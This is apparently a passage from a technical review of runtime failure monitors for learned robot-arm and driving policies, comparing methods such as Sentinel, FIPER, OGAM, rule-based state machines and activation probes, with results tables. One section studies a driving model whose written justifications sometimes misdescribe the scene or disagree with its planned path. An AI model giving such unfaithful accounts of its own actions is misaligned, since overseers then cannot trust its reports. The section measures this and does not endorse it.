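A better language model would not have helped much. The 500 episodes with an extra object happen to contain 250 failures and 250 successes. The next table adds a perfect resemblance detector, which flags every look-alike and no neutral object.

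| Monitor | Share of failures flagged | Share of successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of resemblance | 54% | 46% |
| Language model | 52% | 50% |
| Autoencoder | 41% | 34% |

Random alarms would give equal numbers in each row. Even the perfect judge does only slightly better than random, because look-alikes caused few failures that a neutral object would not have caused. If the failure rates add up, about 75 of the 136 failures with look-alikes would have happened on an empty table, and another 39 would have happened with any extra object. That leaves about 22 failures, or 16%, due to resemblance, which is the only cause the prompt covered.

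### Failures with no visible cause

Some failures matched the researchers' expectations, such as CLIPort mistaking the purple spatula for a purple block. Many others had no clear cause. The arm repeatedly reached for empty parts of the table, even with no distractor present, and did so more often with neutral objects. This may be because CLIPort always goes to the highest-scoring pixel, however low the score, so it reaches somewhere even when it has found nothing to pick up.

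Colour may explain some of the 30% of failures without a distractor. *CLIPort* reports that a policy trained on all its tasks scored 100 out of 100 at putting blocks in bowls with colours from its training, but 45.8 on a test set that included orange, purple, pink and white, which it had not trained on. The Stanford experiment used all four of those colours. This is a guess, because Elhafsi and colleagues do not break the failures down by colour, and their version of the policy may have seen more colours. If the guess is right, checking the instruction against a list of training colours might have predicted failures better than either monitor.

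Training data can also cause failures whose cause is not visible in the scene. When the CLIPort team trained a real arm, only one example involved yellow blocks, and the bowl in it was blue. The policy then had difficulty putting yellow blocks in bowls of any other colour. A monitor that looks for confusing objects would not flag a yellow block and a red bowl.

Newer policies have similar problems. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), when the researchers moved the target to a new position, a real arm controlled by the model π0.5 still tried to grasp at coordinates it had memorised from training. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), unstable grasps, repeated motions and confusion about the state of the task were much more common than imprecise positioning. None of these failures is visible in the scene before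 the arm moves, so a monitor has to read the policy's actions to catch them, as the one in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) does.

Resemblance matters more for some policies. *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (2026) tested several learned policies on picking out a particular object. The policies succeeded in 66% to 93% of trials when the target was alone, but three of them succeeded in only 13% to 50% when similar objects were on the table. By contrast, π0.5 correctly refused to grasp a red block in place of a red apple in 85% of trials, though it did much worse in cluttered scenes.

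*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) compared three vision-language-action models in thousands of cluttered simulated scenes. The best model succeeded in 48% of the scenes, and at least one of the three succeeded in about 67%, so in roughly a fifth of the scenes the best model failed where another succeeded. A monitor that examines only the scene gives the same verdict whichever model controls the arm, so in those scenes it must be wrong about one of the two models.

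### Telling the monitor about the policy

Elhafsi and colleagues conclude that the language model needs information about what the particular system can and cannot do. The 2023 prompts supply this only indirectly, through examples and general warnings. This gap can also matter in driving. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because it was a useful safety reminder. That is a reasonable view of the billboard, but it doesn't account for a car that stops for every detected sign, which would stop for this one too.

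This information can be measured. *What Matters, When?* (2026) found that the policies studied relied most on colour when choosing an object to pick up and most on shape when choosing a container. A monitor for those policies could weigh colour more heavily for blocks and shape more heavily for bowls, whereas the Stanford prompt treated them alike.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, tested a broader version of the idea on a simulated robot that uses a learned policy to navigate offices by camera. They used language models to sort its recorded collisions into types, such as glass doors, featureless walls and thin protruding objects, and gave this list to a monitor. The table lists F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate on a scale from 0 to 100.

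| Monitor | Familiar conditions | New building |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 method (scene descriptions) | 40.0 | 27.2 |
| Recent camera images, no list of failures | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| Recent camera images and the list | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| Classifier trained on labelled collisions | 78.8 | 22.4 |

The list of known failures added about ten points in both settings. More of the improvement over the 2023 method came from other changes than from the list, probably including the use of images instead of text. Every monitor did much worse in the new building, so the list helps only as far as the same kinds of failure recur.

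### Comparing the two halves of the study

In the driving half, every misleading object made the car stop somewhere unsafe, so flagging the object was the same as predicting the failure. With correct descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 failures. In the arm half, the policy failed in 54% of episodes with a misleading object and about 30% with nothing extra on the table. The two halves differ in much more than the policy, so we can't conclude from them that language-model monitors suit state machines but not learned policies.

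| | Driving | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | State machine | CLIPort |
| Simulator | CARLA | Ravens |
| Scene descriptions | From a detector, then from the simulator | From the simulator |
| Prompt | Included a worked example | No example, flag "just in case" |
| Chances to raise an alarm | Two per second | One per episode |
| What counted as failure | Stopping somewhere unsafe | Any block left outside a bowl |
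| Failures in ordinary scenes | Not given | About 30% |

The definition of failure probably matters most. The billboard was meant to cause an unsafe stop, whereas a block can be left on the table for many reasons. The researchers also designed the driving scenes so that failures were nearly certain, modelling the billboard and truck scenes on known Tesla incidents and adding a detector to pick up the extra signs and lights. They chose the look-alikes for the arm's task by how similar they seemed to people, without first checking that they confused CLIPort.

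CLIPort's low reliability also complicates the comparison. In later work on a faster monitor, Sinha and colleagues define an anomaly as a departure from conditions in which a mature system is known to be reliable. A policy that fails in 30% of ordinary episodes has no such conditions, and its everyday failures are hard to distinguish from those caused by a look-alike. A learned policy that rarely failed in ordinary scenes might be much easier to monitor this way.

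### An experiment that would separate policy from task

Researchers would need to run both types of policy on both tasks to find out whether the type matters. Two of the four combinations already exist. A third, a rule-based arm, would be fairly easy to build because hand-coded scripts produced CLIPort's simulated training data. Those scripts read exact positions from the simulator, so they would need a camera-based detector that finds coloured blocks and can mistake a purple spatula for one.

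The fourth is a learned driver on the billboard and truck scenes. It might not fail where the state machine does. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examined 117 stop-sign violations by a learned driver in CARLA and found that it stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching. Such a driver could pass a stop sign pictured on a billboard without slowing down, in which case an alarm would be false.

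Each scene should also run with and without the misleading object. *Veo-Act* (2026) does this for a robot arm by removing only the distractor and keeping the target's starting position the same, and Gerstenecker and colleagues' route pairs do something similar for driving. A failure would be attributed to the object only if the policy succeeded without it, which would exclude most of the 30% of failures that are unrelated to distractors. Policies that sample their actions at random would need several runs of each scene. A third version with a neutral object would separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of any extra object in view.

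If the type of policy caused the difference in the 2023 results, the rule-based arm should fail almost every time its detector reports the spatula as a block, and the learned driver's failures should be only weakly correlated with the billboards. If both arm policies fail unpredictably and both drivers stop for the billboards, the difference came from the tasks.

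## Monitors built for learned manipulation policies

The 2023 language-model monitor checked the table once, before the arm moved, so it could not detect when the arm reached for empty space. Researchers have since built monitors that follow a learned policy throughout a run. Most use the policy's planned actions or its internal signals and need only successful runs to set an alarm threshold.

### Plans that disagree with each other

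Sentinel, the 2024 monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, works with diffusion policies. Such a policy generates a plan by refining random noise step by step, and can therefore produce different plans from the same camera image. It plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If it plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one.

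Sentinel's statistical test checks whether these overlapping parts agree. At each step, it samples a batch of plans and measures the distance between the old set and the new one. It compares sets because there may be two good ways around an obstacle, and a policy that chooses left or right at random would seem inconsistent half of the time if the test compared only one old plan with one new plan. The distance is close to zero if half of the plans in each set go left and half go right, and large if the old plans all go left and the new ones all go right. Sentinel adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set by conformal calibration.

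A policy can fail while its actions stay consistent, such as when an arm stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model, usually GPT-4o, a video of the run so far, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when an arm has stalled but too slow when it is about to knock something over. An alarm from either part of Sentinel stops the run.

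One simulated test had two mobile arms close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training data and in 41% with boxes of other sizes. The table covers the other sizes.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to images from successful runs | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| GPT-4o, one image | 100% | 100% | 23.2 s |
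| GPT-4o, video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel's statistical test | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Both parts of Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |

The image-similarity monitor raised an alarm on every run because every box looked unfamiliar, including the ones the policy closed. The statistical test did much better because most failures here were erratic. In other simulated tests, where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, the statistical test caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by about 7 percentage points.

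In another test, on a real robot that pushes a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Only ten other successful runs were available for calibration, so the lowest limit it could guarantee on the false alarm rate was 1 in 11, or 9%. The guarantee also covers only the statistical test. GPT-4o, the other part of the monitor, has no calibrated threshold, and since either part can raise the alarm, its false alarms can push the overall rate above that limit.

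### Training a detector on successes

Sampling a batch of plans at every step takes time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sentinel's statistical test took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 plans, while the paper's own monitor, FAIL-Detect, took about 0.04 seconds.

FAIL-Detect scores how far each moment departs from what the robot encountered in successful runs. Its best scoring method uses a network trained to map observations from those runs to a standard normal distribution. The score is an observation's squared distance from the centre of that distribution, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

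The threshold changes during a run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. Xu and colleagues average the scores of successful runs at each moment and place a band above that average. The band is wide enough that a new successful run under the same conditions should stay within it from start to finish with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The tests covered four simulated tasks and two tasks with real arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Some tests changed the conditions, for example by moving the camera up 10 centimetres partway through a run or by crumpling the towel beforehand. Accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. It averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real arms, but both figures use whichever score did best on each task. A score chosen in advance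 would probably do somewhat worse.

The noise-based score had the best accuracy in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons, and Sentinel's test was best in three. Sentinel's alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished. The comparisons left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so they cover only half of that monitor.

The alarms often coincided with a visible event, such as a part slipping from the gripper or both arms dropping a hammer. But on the real arms, when the towel or the starting position was new, thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions sometimes raised an alarm on every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that successful runs in new conditions were often slow and jerky, and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a robot has no such runs when it is first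 used in those conditions.

### Requiring two warning signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain at the same time. It requires both because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene and can be briefly uncertain in a run that goes well.

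FIPER uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The copy is poor on observations unlike those, so a large difference between the two outputs signals an unfamiliar observation.

FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many plans and calculating their entropy, which measures how widely they scatter over the possible actions. Variance would be a poor substitute because it can rate a policy with two clear options as more uncertain than one whose plans are spread evenly. Suppose half of the plans move the hand 10 centimetres to the left and half move it 10 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, and the entropy is 1 bit when positions are sorted into 1-centimetre bins. If the plans instead spread evenly over the 20 centimetres in between,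 the standard deviation falls to 5.8 centimetres, but the entropy rises to log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

Entropy also avoids a weakness in Sentinel's test. When a policy goes from an even split between left and right to all left, it has only settled on a route. Sentinel's distance still jumps because the plans have changed a great deal, while the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps instead of the whole run. A successful run ends when the task is done, but a failed run continues to the time limit, so its total keeps growing. Römer and colleagues found that whole-run totals detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer, which also explains why the alarms come late.

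FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real-world tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The table shows how the results depend on the type of threshold and on whether an alarm needs both signals or just one.

| Signals needed | Threshold | False alarm guarantee | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Band that varies over the run | Yes | 72% | 16% |
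| Both | One fixed value | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Both | Separate value for each moment | No | 92% | 35% |
| Either | One fixed value | Not for the combination | 93% | 57% |
| Either | Separate value for each moment | No | 100% | 95% |

The main result, an accuracy of 0.78, comes from the third row. The guarantee fails there because false alarms at single moments add up over a run. If a policy failed in 5% of its runs, about 12% of the alarms from a monitor with these rates would be correct.

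Even the first row's false alarm rate is above its calibration target, which Römer and colleagues varied between 1% and 10%. The test included successful runs under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same successful runs, and for every method they chose the window length and threshold type that did best across the test tasks.

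Combining the signals helped only moderately. Entropy alone reached an accuracy of 0.74, unfamiliarity alone 0.67, and Sentinel's statistical test 0.68. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 0.66 on sorting blocks to 0.96 on pushing a chair.

### Comparing attention with a successful run

A monitor can also use the attention weights of a vision-language-action model, which control how much each patch of the camera image contributes to the output. For example, it can check whether a model told to move a bowl is attending to the bowl. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) weights attention by its influence on the next action, then divides it among the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, everything else in the scene, and the gripper.

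In a successful run, the policy also attends to the gripper and other things at certain stages, so the share of attention on the named objects is not enough by itself. OGAM therefore compares the whole sequence of attention with one from a successful run, allowing for differences in speed. If the successful sequence is gripper, bowl, bowl, plate and the new one is gripper, gripper, bowl, plate, they match perfectly once the monitor stretches the gripper phase and shortens the bowl phase. The sequence gripper, stove, stove, plate would not match at any speed.

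OGAM checks whether the run so far matches the beginning of the successful run and whether the full sequence has appeared yet. The completion check catches an arm that stalls at the start, which the first check would miss because waiting doesn't break the order. If either measure stays outside its calibrated band for three seconds, OGAM stops the arm. It ignores the first two seconds, so it cannot stop a run before five seconds have passed.

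The test used ten simulated kitchen tasks with a 20-second limit and 13 rewordings of each instruction. All four models completed all ten tasks when given the original wording.

| Model | Success with reworded instructions | Failures stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 48% | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
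| UniVLA | 81% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 92% | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

For π0.5, the median stop came at the earliest moment the rule allows, so in at least half of its failures attention was wrong almost from the start. The perfect score is based on only 11 failures, and a monitor that catches 76% of failures would catch all 11 about one time in twenty. Most of the failures OGAM did not catch were physical, where the model attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

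Darwish and colleagues also tested other signals with the same stopping rule, again calibrated for 5% false stops. The table gives the share of failures each signal caught.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Attention on the named objects only | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| The arm's actions, compared with a successful run | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
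| Agreement between plans, as in Sentinel | not applicable | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| Uncertainty about actions, as in FIPER | 15% | not applicable | 60% | 91% |

Comparing the arm's actions does nearly as well as OGAM on three of the four models and needs no access to their internals. The last two rows test single signals from Sentinel and FIPER, not the full monitors.

Darwish and colleagues did all of this in simulation and used recordings to work out when OGAM would have stopped each run. The calibration reuses the same successful runs in several steps, so there is no proof that it meets the 5% target.

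OGAM also needs a successful run to compare with. Darwish and colleagues generated 87 new instructions by recombining verbs and objects from one kitchen scene. A robot could sensibly carry out 24 of them, but none of the four models completed any of the 24. OpenVLA often carried out or attempted a task from its training, whatever the instruction. Without a successful run, OGAM can only reject such instructions.

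### Stopping the arm and correcting its actions

Cao and colleagues tested a monitor whose alarm does stop the arm. It uses the betting test described earlier, in which a running total grows when a learned safety function rises more than it should. They ran π0.5 on three tasks, including putting a wine bottle on a rack, and introduced six faults. Some rotated the arm's commands by 90 degrees or more, and others pushed the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When an alarm went off, the motion command dropped to zero and the joint brakes locked.

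They then used the recorded runs to correct the policy. For π0.5, they adjusted the actions it outputs, so the trial doesn't show what retraining the network would achieve. The table covers 180 faulty runs in each condition.

| | No stop | Stop at the alarm | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | 137 | 137 | 33 |
| Arm left the workspace | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 | 101 |

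Stopping the arm prevented 64 of the 83 unsafe runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by two. The reduction was small because the arm rarely finished a task with the faults active. In most of the 19 runs that remained unsafe, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it.

The alarm threshold started at about 4, to catch problems early, and rose to 10 during the run. Starting lower raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. With a constant threshold of 10, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19.

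The faults were in the commands and forces acting on the arm, not in the policy's decisions. A constant rotation of every command is also among the easiest errors to correct from recorded data. Using such data to correct an arm that reaches for the wrong object would be harder.

### State machines that check learned policies

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways to judge a robot's behaviour. They find that judgments that need fewer resources and come earlier give less information about the task itself. Attention and uncertainty take almost no extra resources to measure, but they describe the policy rather than the task. Written rules describe the task more directly, as long as the system has access to the true positions and states of the objects.

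Two benchmarks from 2026 apply written rules to learned policies by turning each rule into a small state machine. One rule in Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, is that a robot must close a jar before lifting it. In temporal logic this is (not lifted) W closed, and the state machine for it works much like the "stop owed" variable for the stop-sign car:

- **Lid owed.** The machine starts here and checks the simulator's state at every step.
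- **Free.** If the robot closes the jar, the machine moves here and stays, since the rule can no longer fail.
- **Violated.** If the robot lifts the jar while it is still open, the machine moves here and stays.

The learned policy controls the arm throughout, and the state machine only records the verdict. A run can therefore complete its task but break a rule, or fail its task without breaking one.

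Peng and colleagues ran over 23,000 tests on household tasks such as stacking dishes and putting objects in a cabinet. Models without extra training looked safe, with no violation in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed at most 1.8% of tasks. In half to four fifths of the runs without violations, the arm never touched a relevant object.

The overall violation rate is the share of runs in which the arm touches something relevant, multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. For π0.5 this was about 41% × 54%, or 22%. After training on demonstrations that the same state machines had confirmed as safe, it was about 84% × 21%, or 17.5%. The overall rate fell less than the rate in runs with contact because the trained model made contact twice as often. For an earlier model, π0, training raised the overall rate from 17% to 24%, even though the rate in runs with contact fell.

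Among the trained models, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a rule. π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0 violated rules in 23.8% of its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%. Only 7.5% to 29.8% of runs were both successful and safe, depending on the model. More demonstrations of the same kind did not reliably raise that share on the cabinet tasks.

Peng and colleagues also compared simulated and real arms in 12 matched settings. Success rates were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Human operators scored the real runs because the state machines depend on information that only the simulator provides. This difference in scoring may explain some of the disagreement.

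*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) uses ten rule templates that apply to many objects. One requires the robot to keep a stable grasp on an object from pickup to release. The state machine returns to its start state once the robot recovers, whereas an ordinary one would stay in its violated state after the first unstable grasp. It can therefore count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts. SafeManip divides the number of violations by the number of opportunities, such as grasps, so a robot doesn't score better just by doing less.

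Seven policies were tested in two simulators. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, a set of longer kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, so the more successful policies seemed less safe. But the RoboCasa365 result comes from only five policies, and a correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in five, so it is weak evidence that more capable policies are less safe on complex tasks.

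The comparison within policies is stronger. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, so success indicates some degree of safety. Plating and serving food was an exception, with about 0.10 violations per opportunity in successful runs and 0.06 in all runs, and a monitor that only tracks progress would pass the successful runs despite their violations.

### Stopping an arm and stopping a car

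An alarm from Sentinel or OGAM is meant to stop the arm, as in the trial by Cao and colleagues. Stopping is usually safe, and the rules in *ManiGuard* help explain why. Each rule forbids something either outright or until something else has happened, so an arm that stops before lifting the open jar will never break the rule about lids.

Stopping the robot can violate a rule that requires something to happen eventually. One template in *SafeManip* requires a robot that has knocked into a cabinet door to back away and then restore the door, so an arm that freezes halfway violates the rule. In one of the tests by Darwish and colleagues, OpenVLA, instructed to put a rack in the stove, turned the stove on and left it unattended. Locking the joints at that point would have left the stove on.

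A car in traffic always has such duties. It has to leave a junction once it has entered, and on a freeway it has to keep moving or reach the shoulder. The state machine failed at the billboard by stopping in the lane, and a monitor whose only fallback is to stop could cause the same failure with a false alarm. OGAM wrongly stopped about 4% of successful 20-second runs. At that rate, an hour of driving, or 180 such periods, would include about seven needless stops.

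Delays also matter much more in driving than in manipulation. At 15 metres per second, a car would travel 22 metres during one step of Sentinel's statistical test, based on the run time Xu and colleagues measured. It would travel 75 metres, twice its comfortable stopping distance, before OGAM could raise its first alarm.

The signals are easier to transfer to driving than the fallback. A learned driving policy also replans several times before it finishes a path, so a monitor can compare the overlapping parts of successive plans. However, other road users give the policy good reasons to change its plan, for instance when the car ahead brakes, and the monitor would have to distinguish these justified changes from erratic ones. A lack of progress is also harder to interpret, because a car may be correctly waiting at a red light.

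Handing control to a person avoids stopping in the lane. Wan and colleagues describe HG-DAgger, a version of the DAgger training method that researchers have tried in simulated and real driving. A human driver watches the policy and takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, and the driver's corrections become new training data. The method also records how uncertain the policy was at each takeover to set an alarm threshold. The threshold is therefore based on moments of real danger, which are missing from the data when a monitor is calibrated only on successful runs. Collecting this data requires a driver ready to take over at any time.

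## Monitors built for learned driving policies

A car in traffic cannot simply stop in place as a robot arm can, so a monitor for a learned driver has to warn early enough for a sensible fallback or correct the plan while the car keeps moving. Some recent monitors use the network's internal activations, some use the reasoning that certain models write before they drive, and others check the path or command that the model outputs. Nearly all the experiments ran in simulation, and only the monitors that change the path or command affected the driving.

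### Warning signs inside the network

Many end-to-end planners compute separate sets of vectors (lists of numbers) for other road users, the car's own motion and the map. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether these vectors contain signs of an approaching failure. Their monitor, the Structured Representation Probe, leaves the planner unchanged. It multiplies each vector by learned weights to get a risk score, with different weights for road users, the car and the map, and then combines the scores ℓ₁ to ℓ_N into one:

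g = log[(e^ℓ₁ + … + e^ℓ_N) / N]

If a scene has 20 elements, and one pedestrian scores 4 while everything else scores −3, the plain average is −2.65, or a risk of 7%. The formula gives 1.02, or 74%, so one dangerous element can trigger an alarm even when the rest are harmless. Dividing by N keeps a busy street from scoring higher just because it contains more objects.

The probe needs examples of failures for training, whereas most of the monitors for robot arms need only successes. Liang and colleagues ran three planners (DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD) on Bench2Drive's 220 routes and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They labelled the two seconds before each event as dangerous, trained a separate probe for each planner on 132 routes, and tested it on 44 others.

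The table compares the probe with two other monitors. One tracks how much the planner's recent plans and controls change, much as Sentinel does for robot arms. The other, TRFD, tests the plan against alternative movements of the surrounding traffic. Each monitor's threshold allows alarms at 5% of normal moments, or three seconds per minute of normal driving. A missed failure counts as zero warning time.

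| Planner | Monitor | ROC-AUC | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Changes in plans | 0.715 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | TRFD | 0.496 | 32.0% | 0.34 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Changes in plans | 0.751 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | TRFD | 0.520 | 48.9% | 0.65 s |
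| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Changes in plans | 0.810 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
| VAD | TRFD | 0.639 | 66.7% | 0.85 s |

The probe is best at telling dangerous moments from normal ones for all three planners, but it warns of clearly more failures only on UniAD. Luck also contributes to the fourth column, because a single alarm anywhere in the two seconds before a failure counts as a warning. On DriveTransformer, TRFD's ROC-AUC is no better than guessing, yet it "warned" of 32% of failures. That 32% is therefore a better baseline than zero for the probe's 49.7%.

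When the probe warns of a DriveTransformer failure, it gives about 1.4 seconds of notice on average (0.70 / 0.497). At 15 metres per second, the car covers 21 metres in that time. Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops it in 14 metres, so an automatic fallback could still prevent many collisions if it started within about half a second. Comfortable braking takes 37.5 metres, and a person taking the wheel would probably be too late.

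The probes' thresholds, fixed in advance, carried over well to new roads. On 220 new Bench2Drive routes, the probes warned of 69% to 72% of failures and raised false alarms at 2.7% to 6.4% of normal moments. On 20 routes from another CARLA test, they warned of 50% to 68% of failures. The simulator and the planners stayed the same, however, so this was a milder change than the new towels and starting positions that made the thresholds for robot arms less reliable.

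The DriveTransformer probe relies mostly on the vectors for the car's own motion. When Liang and colleagues removed these from the trained probe, the share of failures with a warning fell from 68% to 41% on the new routes. Removing the map vectors made almost no difference. The probe therefore seems to detect mainly that the planner is heading into a bad manoeuvre, which a monitor that examines only the scene would miss.

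The probe adds between 0.2% and 2.7% to the planner's computing time. Its training labels may contain some noise. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller can override UniAD's steering, so if that controller was used here, it may have caused some of UniAD's recorded failures.

### Stated reasoning against the planned path

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short justification before each path, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." Yu and colleagues treat this justification as a requirement for the path. The justification is already expressed in terms of lanes, lights and other cars, unlike the network's activations.

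They first checked by hand whether the sentences were reliable, using 150 sentence-path pairs from a simulator that reconstructs real drives. A sentence counted as reliable if it was true of the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported it. Only 100 of the 150 met all three criteria. Most of the others described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in fact in the next lane. Sentences about keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

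Among the 100 pairs with a reliable sentence, 26 paths did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Detecting such mismatches automatically is hard because a path is only a list of positions and speeds. In one case, the model wrote that it would move left to avoid a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the model had stated.

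The best monitor therefore takes the lane's shape from a detailed map and gives the path's distance from the lane centre at each moment to a language model, which scores the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The table shows the results for three versions of the monitor and a simple check that flags any road user within two seconds' travel.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching paths flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
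|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases compared with movement labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, raw positions | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, positions relative to the lane | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Two-second distance check | | | 4 | 33 |

Most mismatched paths were safe, but they were unsafe more often than matching paths. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching paths (3%). If a monitor detected mismatches perfectly, nearly three quarters of its alarms would therefore be for safe paths. Because only nine paths were unsafe, Yu and colleagues collected 15 more unsafe paths from hazardous scenes. Ten of these did not match their sentences, and the best monitor flagged 7 of the 15.

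A path can match its sentence and still be unsafe. Two of the nine unsafe paths and five of the additional 15 did what their sentences described, so no check of this kind could be expected to catch them. The sentence can also describe a dangerous maneuver. In one pair, the model wrote "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" while an oncoming car was in the other lane, and a path that followed this instruction would still count as a match.

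Yu and colleagues removed such sentences by hand before they tested the monitor, but a car would need to do this automatically. The 50 pairs they removed contained 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the whole collection, so the main test covers only the other 9.

A match also does not show that the sentence is the reason for the path. Research on language models has found that written reasoning can be a justification made up afterwards. Among the driving studies that Yu and colleagues review, one found that reasoning influences actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in another model, ORION. A mismatch in ORION would still show that its two outputs disagree, but a match would reveal little about why the car moves as it does.

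Speed is another problem, because the driving model makes a new plan ten times a second. With the lane information, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds per check, and a small Qwen model running locally took 30.5 seconds. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took 0.1 seconds but flagged 22 of the 74 matching paths. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, but Yu and colleagues could not time it.

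In a test with the Qwen model, waiting for two alarms in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

### Safety rules on the final command

Another approach is to limit the learned driver's commands before they reach the controls. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues put a guard that does this between TFv6 and the simulated car. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. Each rule limits either the steering angle or the throttle and brake command, which ranges from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle).

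For the red-light rule, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can stop before the line, √(2ad). With d = 10 m to the line and braking of a = 4 m/s², this is 8.9 m/s, so a car travelling at 12 m/s is 3.1 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a fixed speed, say 10 m/s, and sets the negative of the result, −0.31, as the upper limit on the control command. If TFv6 outputs a throttle of 0.4, the guard replaces it with braking at −0.31, but it leaves the command unchanged if TFv6 is already braking at −0.5.

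The obstacle rule uses a stopping-distance formula like that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It considers only objects close to TFv6's planned path, so parked cars beside the road do not cause braking. It also uses radar directly, which lets it brake for solid objects that the network fails to recognise, such as a wall painted to look like open road.

| Fail2Drive result | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with the guard |
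|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
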